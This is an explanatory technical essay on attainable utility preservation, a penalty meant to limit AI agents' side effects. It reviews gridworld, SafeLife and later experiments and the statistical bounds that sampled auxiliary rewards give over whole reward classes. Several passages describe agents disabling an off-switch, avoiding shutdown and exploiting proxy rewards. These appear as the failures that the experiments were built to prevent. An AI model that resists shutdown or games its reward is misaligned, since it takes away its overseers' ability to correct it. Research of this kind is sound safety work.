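# Sampled auxiliary rewards and impact guarantees for whole classes of reward functions

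## What are auxiliary rewards, and what would an impact guarantee say?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial agent. Designers specify the agent's task with a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. AUP subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how much the agent could collect under certain other reward functions, called auxiliary rewards. AUP uses these only to measure how an action affects the agent's options, not as goals for the agent. If the best attainable score on many of them stays the same, the action has probably left those options intact.

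Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* and found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards could keep agents in small simulated worlds from doing lasting damage. Experiments have used between one and a few dozen auxiliary rewards. A safety guarantee would have to cover many more, because the designers have not yet managed to write down the reward that ultimately matters. How far results on a few auxiliary rewards carry over to every reward in a stated class is a mathematical question, and answering it requires some definitions.

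### Optimal value, and the cost of a wrong reward

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action alone, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

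The optimal value V_R(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from state s under the reward function R. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) also call it "attainable utility" in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The action value Q_R(s, a) is the largest expected sum when the agent must first take action a and then acts optimally for R. The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

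Designers often get rewards wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, still assume that a designer normally works with a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true objective. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues describe specification as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct what went wrong. A corrected reward redirects a factory robot that drove to the wrong place, but if the robot has wrecked the machine that makes the widgets, no policy can now score well on the corrected reward. The wreck also lowers the attainable score on most other goals that involve the machine, so a drop on unrelated goals may warn of a drop on the unknown correct one. This inference relies on the empirical assumption that optimal values rise and fall together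 across rewards.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later made this game precise. At each step the agent has a fixed probability p of learning the true reward, which is drawn from a known probability distribution. Until then, the agent does best by maximising the average reward minus p/(1−p) times the average drop in optimal value, measured against a baseline policy such as doing nothing. At p = 0.1 the weight is 1/9. (By this formula the weight shrinks to zero as p goes to zero, although Turner writes that it grows without limit.) So if the designers can state the distribution, the average drop is the right quantity to control.

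### The AUP penalty and the value loss

In its averaged form, with n auxiliary rewards, the AUP reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. Q_i(s, a) is what the agent could still collect under the i-th auxiliary reward if it took action a now, and Q_i(s, ∅) is what it could collect if it paused for a step instead. Their difference is the change due to the action. Dividing the sum over all n auxiliary rewards by n gives an average. The number λ, zero or larger, sets the penalty's weight relative to the task reward. The 2019 version instead divides the sum by a scale, such as the total of the Q_i(s, ∅). With that scale, an action that reduces every auxiliary action value to zero receives a penalty of exactly λ.

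The absolute value penalises gains in attainable utility as much as losses, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues justify this with a case in which doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that avoids the shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly every reward function, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice between penalising the absolute change and penalising only the decrease as independent of the set of rewards.

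A guarantee about lost options concerns the decrease. For a single reward R, the value loss of an action is

loss_R(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (V_R(after ∅) − V_R(after a))

where V_R(after a) is the expected optimal value of the state that follows a. The factor 1 − γ puts values on a readable scale. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the normalised value, (1−γ) times the discounted value, also lies between 0 and 1. A value loss of 0.5 then means that half of the largest conceivable score has gone.

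If the reward depends only on the state, a drop in action value can be converted to a value loss. In that case, Q_R(s, a) = R(s) + γ · V_R(after a), and R(s) cancels when we compare a with ∅, so Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, a) = γ/(1−γ) · loss_R(s, a). At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so a raw drop of 9.9 in action value is a value loss of 0.1.

An average can hide a much larger change on a single auxiliary reward. With 30 auxiliary rewards, an average normalised change of 0.01 is compatible with no change on 29 of them and a loss of 0.3 on the last.

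### Three reward classes

A reward class is a stated set of reward functions. It needs some limit on size, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its value loss by ten. (Adding a constant to a reward does nothing, since both values rise by the same amount.) Three classes come up repeatedly:

- Bounded rewards on states: every R with 0 ≤ R(s) ≤ 1 for all s. Nothing ties the reward of one state to that of another, so two states that differ by a speck of dust may have rewards 0 and 1.
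- Linear rewards: every R(s) = w·φ(s) with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, such as how many red widgets it contains, w is a list of weights, w·φ(s) is the weighted sum, and ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, a 2021 paper, judges sets of policies by the worst reward in this class.
- Lipschitz rewards: every R with |R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ for all pairs of states. States with similar features must have similar rewards, and L says how fast the reward may change.

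The linear class is contained in the Lipschitz class with L = 1. A linear reward's values at states s and s′ differ by w·(φ(s) − φ(s′)), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖w‖ times the feature distance. A bound for all 1-Lipschitz rewards therefore covers the linear ones, but a bound for the linear rewards need not cover all 1-Lipschitz ones.

Having to specify a class of reward functions is a real drawback of a guarantee for a whole class. Robust optimisation, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return over a feasible set of rewards, has the same requirement, and both early AUP papers set it aside because they do not assume that designers can specify such a set. Liu and colleagues accept the requirement. They assume that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy and optimise against the worst reward that fits this assumption. Anyone who wants a guarantee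 for a whole class has to make some assumption of this kind, and the guarantee does not cover a true reward outside the class.

### Three claims about impact

"This action has low impact" can mean at least three things, for some small tolerance ε:

- The loss is small for the sampled rewards: loss_R(s, a) ≤ ε for each of the auxiliary rewards R_1, …, R_n.
- The loss is small on average or for most rewards: under a task distribution D, the mean loss is at most ε, or a reward drawn from D has only a small probability δ of losing more than ε.
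- The loss is small for every reward in the class: loss_R(s, a) ≤ ε without exception. A proof of this is a class-wide guarantee, and it amounts to a bound on the worst-case loss, the largest value loss of any reward in the class.

The AUP penalty directly measures impact on the auxiliary rewards. Turner shows that if the designer draws those rewards at random from a distribution D, the penalty is also a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses the average over the random draws to approximate the average over all of D. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) likewise averages over possible future tasks. But the correct reward can have probability zero under D.

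Theorists who study exploration in reinforcement learning make the same distinction. The algorithm in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explores without seeing any reward, then finds near-optimal policies for N arbitrary tasks. The number of episodes in its bound grows with log N, so the bound gives no guarantee for an infinite class. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this setting with "reward-free" exploration, where the same data must serve all possible rewards at once, including those designed by an adversary.

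Class-wide guarantees exist for easy cases. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove one for all bounded rewards. Suppose that after the action the agent can reach, with certainty and in k steps, the state the no-op would have led to. Whatever the reward, the agent can go to that state, collecting nothing on the way in the worst case, and then act optimally. So V_R(after a) ≥ γ^k · V_R(after ∅), and the value loss is at most 1 − γ^k. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01 for one step and about 0.096 for ten. For irreversible actions, which are the ones people worry about, there is no such k, so the argument gives no bound. A limit per action also allows losses to accumulate. Where doing nothing leaves the world as it is, a hundred actions that each lose 0.01 can use up the whole value.

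*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems for which a verifier proves, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that the AI meets a safety specification for all inputs. If the specification is that no reward in the class loses more than ε, a single reward that loses more than ε violates it. Finding no such reward in a sample does not rule one out, and neither does a low average loss. The framework also allows bounds on the probability of a violation, and distributions over specifications. A result about most rewards could be enough for a weaker specification of this kind.

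### The widget example

A workshop has enough metal for one red widget and one blue one. The features of a state are the number of red widgets and the number of blue widgets. After the no-op, the agent can end with a red widget (1, 0), a blue one (0, 1) or both (1, 1). The action being assessed uses up half the metal, and after it the agent can end with (1, 0) or (0, 1) but not both. We ignore travel time, so the agent is in its chosen end state at once and stays there. The normalised value of a reward function is then the highest reward among the end states the agent can reach.

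| Reward | Best value after the no-op | Best value after the action | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: number of red widgets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue: number of blue widgets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red plus blue, halved to stay between 0 and 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

With "red" and "blue" as the auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty for the action is zero for any λ. Adding "red plus blue" to the set would raise the average normalised change to (0 + 0 + ½)/3 = 1/6. The absolute value bars make no difference here because every end state available after the action was also available after the no-op, so the action cannot increase the attainable value of any reward.

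The zeros come from the maximum in the definition of optimal value. After the action, the agent can still score 1 on "red" and 1 on "blue", but it needs a different policy for each, and it can use only one policy for "red plus blue". In general, the optimal value of a sum of two rewards is at most the sum of their optimal values. In the workshop, without the halving, the two are equal before the action (2 and 1 + 1). Afterwards, the optimal value of the sum is only 1, while the optimal values of "red" and "blue" are still 1 each. The damage shows up even for an ordinary goal, since the halved reward is that of an owner who earns the same on every widget. Its weights are (½, ½), of length about 0.71, so it belongs to all three classes, with L = 1 for the Lipschitz one.

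## What have experiments with few auxiliary rewards shown?

In the widget workshop example, two auxiliary rewards did not reveal a loss of one half on a third reward. That example is contrived, and most experiments with AUP use auxiliary rewards drawn at random or taken from training data. The main evidence comes from three studies published from 2019 to 2022, which used 30, 1 and 20 auxiliary rewards by default. In all three, AUP agents avoided many of the side effects that the researchers set up. Only the 2022 study also scored the agents on many new rewards, and those results were mixed.

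### Thirty random rewards in five small worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time or does nothing. Each of the five levels offers one side effect:

- Options: the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- Damage: the direct route runs into a person pacing back and forth, and contact removes the person from the board.
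- Correction: an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it, which it should not do.
- Offset: the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and should not put the vase back afterwards.
- Interference: a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

Finishing the task earned a reward of 1. The side effect cost 2 points in a performance score that the agent never observed.

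Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary reward by giving every state its own random number between 0 and 1. A state is a complete configuration of the board, so the reward might be 0.9 when the agent stands in one square with the crate in the middle, and 0.1 when it stands one square further on. The default was 30 such rewards, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agent learned the optimal values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000.

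In Options, five auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal values are correlated across rewards. They argue that without this correlation, one would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The results also depended on λ and the discount factor. With a small λ, the side effects in Options came back. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal on any level where that ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is then negative. A low discount factor increased the penalty for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on the squares next to the agent.

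Turner and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time. A tick in the table means the best outcome for that level.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP without planning ("model-free") | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, penalising decreases only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
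| AUP, compared with never having acted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability method penalises an agent for losing access to states. In AUP's terms, it has one auxiliary reward for every state on the board, yet it failed two levels that AUP passed. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its other design choices, and expect that it would pass all five levels with AUP's baseline and absolute value, which penalises gains as well as losses. If they are right, covering every state did not make up for an unsuitable baseline or for ignoring gains.

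Adding more auxiliary rewards would also not have fixed the model-free agent's failure in Correction. The agent compares disabling the off-switch now with waiting one step. It can still disable the switch after waiting, so the best attainable score is almost the same either way. In Turner and colleagues' example, a single auxiliary reward pays 1 per step while the agent is on. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. The planning agent avoids the problem by simulating several steps of inaction before it compares values.

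A DeepMind post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, supports one row of the table. In another small world, penalties on reachability and on attainable utility both led the agent to interfere with events around it when they measured change from the starting state.

Five hand-made boards with one side effect each are weak evidence for any claim about a reward class. Whether an agent passes a level also depends on a single unobserved reward, which subtracts 2 points for the side effect.

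### One learned reward in SafeLife

Larger worlds seemed likely to need more auxiliary rewards. As the forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation* explains, if AUP works by approximately preserving access to states, then a world with a billion states should require a large sample of random rewards to detect which states an action makes unreachable.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a benchmark for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The benchmark scores agents on their task reward and separately on the damage they do. The first agents trained on it performed well on the task but caused large side effects.

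In 2020, Turner and colleagues took AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. Giving each state its own random number was no longer practical, since the agent could never learn the optimal values for such a reward over billions of states. They trained the agent in four stages instead:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and collects images of the game.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, learns to compress each image to one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
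3. Over the next million steps, a second network learns the action values for this reward.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. Each level contained scattered, fragile patterns of green cells, and neither agent was rewarded for leaving them intact. The side-effect score measures how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

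In the "append" tasks the agent has to create grey cells in marked areas, and in the "prune" task it has to remove red ones. The "spawn" task also contains generators that produce new yellow cells at random.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| append-still | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
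| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar to PPO's |

This is a striking result for a single reward that nobody designed with green cells in mind, and it is evidence against the idea that the number of rewards must grow with the number of states. It is less informative about reward classes. The encoder's output depends on which images the random exploration produced and on how training went. Turner and colleagues call the reward randomly generated, and chance does play a part. But they don't state a distribution from which it was drawn, so the AUP penalty here does not estimate an average over any declared class.

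They also tried a variant that comes closer to such a draw. It replaces the autoencoder with a random projection, which shrinks the image and then adds up its pixels with random weights between 0 and 1. This variant did worse. On prune-still-easy it only matched PPO. On append-still-easy its side effects matched those of DQN, another standard algorithm trained without a penalty, and on append-still it did slightly worse than the main version. It helped a lot only on append-spawn, where it cut PPO's side effects by 48%. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary reward, however, because the published settings list a λ of 0.001 for the projection variant, while the main version's λ rose to 0.1.

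Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a much cruder penalty, which subtracts reward for every cell that differs from its initial state. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP on append-still and prune-still-easy. That is unsurprising, because the penalty is close to the side-effect score in worlds where little changes by itself. But the agent earned less task reward than AUP, and on append-spawn it usually earned none.

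Each agent was evaluated on the same eight levels it trained on, so the main results do not measure performance on new levels. Each task had 18 runs, and the results varied noticeably with the set of levels. The conference reviewers of Turner and colleagues' paper were generally enthusiastic, but one thought the experiments should count only as a proof of concept, and another pointed out that several of the main learning curves overlap heavily.

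### Why did more rewards do worse?

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy, including the number of auxiliary rewards (1, 2, 4 or 8). Adding rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but SafeLife agents with more than two did poorly, which surprised the researchers.

In this sweep, the default agent with one auxiliary reward earned 98% of PPO's task reward and caused just over half of its side effects. In the main comparison on the same task, the side-effect figure was only 27.8%. The sweep used different runs and averaged over the last 100 episodes, and the gap gives an idea of how much these percentages vary between set-ups.

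One possible explanation is that the agent learned some of the auxiliary values badly. Turner and colleagues propose this explanation for a related finding, that side effects mostly increased when the autoencoder compressed each image to 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one. Their training curves suggest that rewards built from more numbers were harder to learn. A reviewer objected that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a richer reward from that of a badly learned value. This objection applies to any test of AUP with neural networks, because the penalty then uses estimates of the optimal values.

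They also suggest that the penalty may have succeeded with one auxiliary reward partly because it acted as reward shaping, which means extra reward that happens to guide a learner towards its task. AUP agents began training on their task more than a million steps later than PPO, yet on two tasks they reached PPO's final reward at about the same time. If shaping contributed, some of the benefit came from easier learning rather than from preserved options.

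The sweep has a further problem, which follows from the way Turner and colleagues describe it. While they varied the number of rewards, they left the encoder at its default size of one number. Every auxiliary reward was then either that number itself or the number times a positive constant. Since rescaling a reward only rescales its optimal values, the average penalty for eight such rewards would, with exact values, be

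(1/8) · Σᵢ cᵢ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where Q belongs to the encoder's output. This is the penalty for one reward times the average of the constants. So the eight rewards stood for one goal, and the poor results must come from errors in the separately trained networks, from a change in the effective size of λ, or from chance. Whether eight different goals would do worse than one in SafeLife is a question that this sweep leaves open.

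### A thousand fresh rewards

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) went back to the Options and Damage levels, which are small enough that optimal values can be computed exactly. They gave the AUP agent 20 auxiliary rewards, each of which again assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Then they drew 1,000 new rewards in the same way and scored the agent on each.

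The score simulates a late correction, in which the agent acts for ten steps before the designers reveal the new reward. It is the discounted sum of what the agent earned under the new reward during those steps, plus the discounted optimal value from the state it had reached. For comparison, a "vanilla" agent that had optimised the task reward with no penalty went through the same procedure.

| AUP's score minus the vanilla agent's | Options | Damage |
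|---|---|---|
| Fresh rewards on which AUP was ahead, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
| Mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the "true" reward | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the inverse of the true reward | −2 | −20 |

At γ = 0.996, the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 250. The mean advantage is therefore about 6% of this maximum in Options and about 0.5% in Damage. In both levels, a minority of rewards with very large gains pulled the mean above the median.

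The true reward in the table gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. If the penalty recurs at every step, its discounted total is 2/(1 − 0.996) = 500, so AUP avoided almost all of it. Turner and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they had designed AUP to pass these levels. They put more weight on the result for the inverse reward, which penalises the goal and rewards the side effect. AUP lost very little under that reward, because the agent could still cause the side effect after the correction.

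The fresh rewards are the most useful part for judging a class-wide guarantee. In Damage, on 507 of 1,000 rewards from the distribution that supplied its auxiliary rewards, the AUP agent did no better than an agent that ignores side effects. In Options the same was true of 220. The test also doesn't directly measure value loss. It compares two agents that both act, while value loss compares an action with the no-op, so AUP could do better on a reward and still have lost much of the value attainable for it.

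Turner and colleagues are unsure why the Damage result was so different. One possible reason is that these rewards depend on the configuration of the whole board, and the agent cannot keep the board in the highest-reward configuration while the person is pacing. It can once the person is gone, so bumping into the person may raise the attainable utility of many random rewards while lowering it for others. If that is right, random rewards of this kind are a poor stand-in for the interests of anyone who cares about the person. The AUP agent would still avoid the collision, because the absolute value penalises gains as well as losses.

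They also ran a version of the penalty without the absolute value and got the same behaviour. That result is hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, penalizes net gains in attainable utility and rewards net losses, which ought to encourage the agent to wedge the crate in the corner.

### Reuse in 2025 and 2026

These studies are four to seven years old, and their agents are tiny by current standards. Recent work has mostly used the penalty for other purposes.

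The closest thing to a replication is *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Its gridworlds contain vats that an agent can smash to take a shortcut, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. As in 2019, the penalty uses 30 random auxiliary rewards, but it covers only decreases.

In the simplest layout, with nobody trapped, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it, so a few dozen random rewards again prevented most of the damage in a very small world. In another very small world with a harder layout, the penalty raised survival only from about 50% to 67%.

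A penalty on lost options discourages valuable irreversible acts as well as harmful ones. The AUP studies had not measured this effect, but it appears in Tong and colleagues' layouts with trapped people. In the basic version, the agent without a penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat happened to stand in its way. With the penalty, 99.7% of vats survived and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. To restore the rescues, they had to add a second term, which applies the same 30 value functions to the trapped person's position.

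Two other papers use a penalty of the same form but do not test it on rewards of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-style average over k auxiliary utilities in a proof about agents that leave their off-switch usable. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the optimal values with scores from arbitrary overseers and list the original method's lack of formal guarantees on violation rates as a limitation. None of the three papers repeats the test on fresh rewards.

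### Are optimal values correlated across rewards?

If an action that lowers the optimal value of one reward usually lowers it for most others, a single auxiliary reward can stand in for the rest. Turner and colleagues inferred this correlation from the success of small auxiliary sets in both the gridworlds and SafeLife. For a simple world, we can calculate the correlation from the definitions. The numbers that follow come from that calculation, not from an experiment.

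Suppose a room contains ten objects, each intact or broken. The agent can break any object but repair none, so from the start it can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. As in the workshop, we ignore travel time, so a reward function's normalised value is its highest reward among the reachable configurations. As in the gridworlds, each reward function assigns every configuration an independent random number between 0 and 1. The highest of N such numbers is N/(N+1) on average.

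Shutdown leaves the agent with a single state, which has a random reward of its own.

- A reward escapes loss only if the off state happens to pay more than all 1,024 configurations, which has a probability of 1 in 1,025.
- The mean loss is 1025/1026 − 1/2, or about 0.5.
- A single random reward shows a loss above 0.1 with a probability of about 0.9.

The correlation hypothesis holds very well here. Almost any auxiliary reward would do, and one is nearly as good as thirty.

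Breaking one object removes the 512 configurations in which that object is intact.

- A random reward loses something exactly when its best configuration is among those 512, which has a probability of 1/2.
- The mean loss is 1024/1025 − 512/513, or about 0.001.
- The reward that pays 1 while that particular object is intact, and 0 otherwise, loses its entire value of 1.

Half of all random rewards therefore reflect the damage, but only slightly, because when the best configuration is gone, one of the remaining 512 gives almost as much reward. With the 2019 scaling and λ = 0.67, the average penalty for breaking the object would be below 0.001. Reaching a goal worth 1 a single step later reduces its discounted value by about 0.004 at γ = 0.996, so the agent would break the object to save one step.

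This offers another explanation for the five rewards that were enough in Options. An auxiliary reward does not need to resemble "don't have side effects" to register the crate. Its best configuration only has to be one that the agent can no longer reach, and with the crate stuck in the corner, every configuration with the crate elsewhere is gone. The board also has only dozens of states, so the second-best option is noticeably worse. Adding more objects to the room leaves the share of affected rewards at one half, which fits the finding that larger worlds do not need more auxiliary rewards. However, each added object also cuts the average loss roughly in half. (SafeLife's encoder reward is of a different kind, so this calculation does not explain its success.)

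The answer also depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose there are 100 objects and 100 possible rewards, each earned by keeping a different object intact. Breaking one object eliminates one reward and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Even shutting down the agent doesn't reduce these rewards, provided nobody else breaks the objects. The correlation between optimal values is therefore strong for actions that take away nearly all of an agent's options, under rewards that depend on those options, and weak for local damage.

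Distance may weaken it further. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, in an addition from 2021, predicts trouble when an agent's effects are far away, for instance on the other side of the world, because such effects need not change what the agent can attain under its auxiliary rewards. The same addition still expresses optimism about robots that handle nearby objects. In the room with 100 objects, though, everything is within reach, and five auxiliary rewards drawn at random from the 100 would miss a given breakage about 95% of the time.

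## What does a random sample prove about the rewards it was drawn from?

Whether one reward can stand in for many depends on the action and on the distribution of rewards, and designers will seldom know enough about either to rely on a single reward. Random sampling gives guarantees that do not need this knowledge. Suppose the designers choose an action to assess, then draw N auxiliary rewards independently from a task distribution D, and can compute each reward's value loss exactly. Two short derivations from standard facts then show what the sample proves about the rest of D. Real AUP agents choose their actions after the draw and usually work with learned values, so the results must be modified before they apply to AUP.

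### The average loss

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true average. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for a sum S of N independent quantities. If each of them lies between 0 and 1, it reads

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ u) ≤ 2 · exp(−2u²/N)

where E[S] is the expected sum. The sample mean is S/N, so putting u = N·t gives

P(|sample mean − true mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2N·t²)

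For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. Solving for t gives √(ln 40 / (2N)), or about 1.36/√N.

AUP penalises the absolute change in normalised value, which lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. The plain value loss can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and this wider range would double the margin. From here on, a gain counts as a loss of zero, so the loss also stays between 0 and 1.

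### The share of rewards with a larger loss

Designers may also want to know how many rewards lose more than some amount b. Suppose that more than a share ε of D does. One draw then misses all of these rewards with a probability below 1 − ε, and N draws all miss them with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. Setting (1 − ε)^N to 0.05 gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

which is close to 3/N for large N. If no sampled loss exceeds b, the designers can say with 95% confidence that at most this share of rewards loses more than b.

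The bound b can also be the largest loss in the sample, even though nobody knows that value before the draw. Let t be the level that separates the top share ε of losses from the rest. If at least one draw reaches t, at most a share ε of rewards have losses above the sample's maximum. This guarantee can fail only if all N draws fall below t, which again has probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

| Auxiliary rewards (N) | Margin on the mean loss | Largest share of rewards that may lose more than every sampled reward |
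|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 45% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.3% |

With one reward, the margin is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so the sample doesn't narrow down the mean. Five rewards were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate in Options, but they are very weak statistical evidence about D, since nearly half of all rewards could lose more than any of the five.

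Thirty rewards are also too few to measure small average losses. In the room with ten objects, breaking one object cost a random reward about 0.001 on average. To bring Hoeffding's margin down to 0.001, the designers would need ln 40 / (2 · 0.001²) draws, or about 1.8 million. (Inequalities that take the variance of the losses into account can need far fewer.)

### The scenario approach

The bound on the share is the simplest case of a method from robust optimisation called the scenario approach. Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest design that satisfies a constraint for every value of an uncertain quantity, such as the strength of a gust of wind. Each value gives its own constraint, and there are usually infinitely many. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, proposed drawing N of these constraints at random and enforcing only those. They proved that with enough draws,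 the resulting design violates only a small portion of the rest.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the best possible bound of this kind. Let V be the probability that the design violates a newly drawn constraint. For a convex problem (one in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable) with d decision variables,

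P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For AUP, the uncertain quantity is the reward R. The only decision variable is a limit x, which should be as small as possible while satisfying loss_R(s, a) ≤ x for every sampled R. The solution is the largest sampled loss. With d = 1, only the term for i = 0 remains, and it equals (1 − ε)^N.

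This holds for any distribution D. If ties between losses have probability zero, the inequality becomes an equality, so nobody can improve on the bound without assuming something about the losses.

The guarantee requires more draws when there are more decision variables. For ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, one variable requires 1,146 draws, while Campi and Garatti list 2,942 for ten. With more variables, an optimiser can fit the sampled constraints more closely without doing equally well on the unsampled ones. Control engineers still use these results. For example, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the scenario approach to make a data-driven controller robust.

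### Why the worst case stays open

Neither bound limits the worst-case loss. If a set of rewards has a small enough probability under D, the loss on those rewards can be total without changing the mean much, and the sample may contain none of them.

In the widget workshop, the action leaves the agent able to make a red widget or a blue one, but not both. Suppose the designers draw the weights w = (w₁, w₂) uniformly from the unit circle. The best end state is worth max(w₁, w₂, w₁ + w₂) after the no-op and max(w₁, w₂) after the action. The loss is therefore the smaller weight if both are positive, and zero otherwise, so it is positive for a quarter of the rewards. The mean loss is (1 − 1/√2)/π, or about 0.093. The worst loss is 1/√2, or about 0.707, which occurs when the weights are positive and equal.

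The probability that all five draws miss the damage is 0.75⁵, or 24%. If they do, the designers would conclude that the mean loss is at most 0.61 and that at most 45% of rewards lose anything. Both conclusions are true, but neither rules out the reward that loses 0.707.

Larger samples get closer to the worst reward but never include it, because any single direction on the circle has probability zero. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) shows that this is typical of scenario problems. If the worst cases together have probability zero, "the worst-case scenarios are almost surely neglected".

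They also show which extra assumptions would limit the gap. The loss must change only gradually as the reward changes, and the neighbourhood of every reward must have at least some known probability. Both are true on the circle:

- Turning w by an angle of r radians changes the loss by at most r.
- The rewards within an angle r of any given reward make up a share r/π of the circle.

Suppose the sample shows that at most a share ε of rewards loses more than b. If the worst reward lost more than b + πε, every reward within an angle of πε, and slightly beyond, would lose more than b, and these would make up more than a share ε, a contradiction. The worst-case loss is therefore at most b + πε. With 1,000 draws, πε is about 0.009, so the bound is barely above b. With 30 draws πε is 0.30, and with five it is 1.4, which makes the bound useless.

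The circle is an easy case because the workshop has only two features. For a given precision, the number of draws in Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the dimension. (A deliberately spaced grid of rewards relies on the same gradual change and removes the element of luck.)

In a world with 100 features, the losses in a random sample can all be far below the largest possible loss. Suppose the action eliminates an end state in which the first feature is 1 and all the others are 0, and leaves only an end state in which every feature is 0. The loss is then w₁ if w₁ is positive, and zero otherwise. The reward with w₁ = 1 and all other weights zero has a loss of 1. But if the designers draw w uniformly from the unit sphere, the mean loss is about 0.04, and the largest of 1,000 sampled losses is typically about 0.3. Only about one reward in 20 million has a loss above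 0.5.

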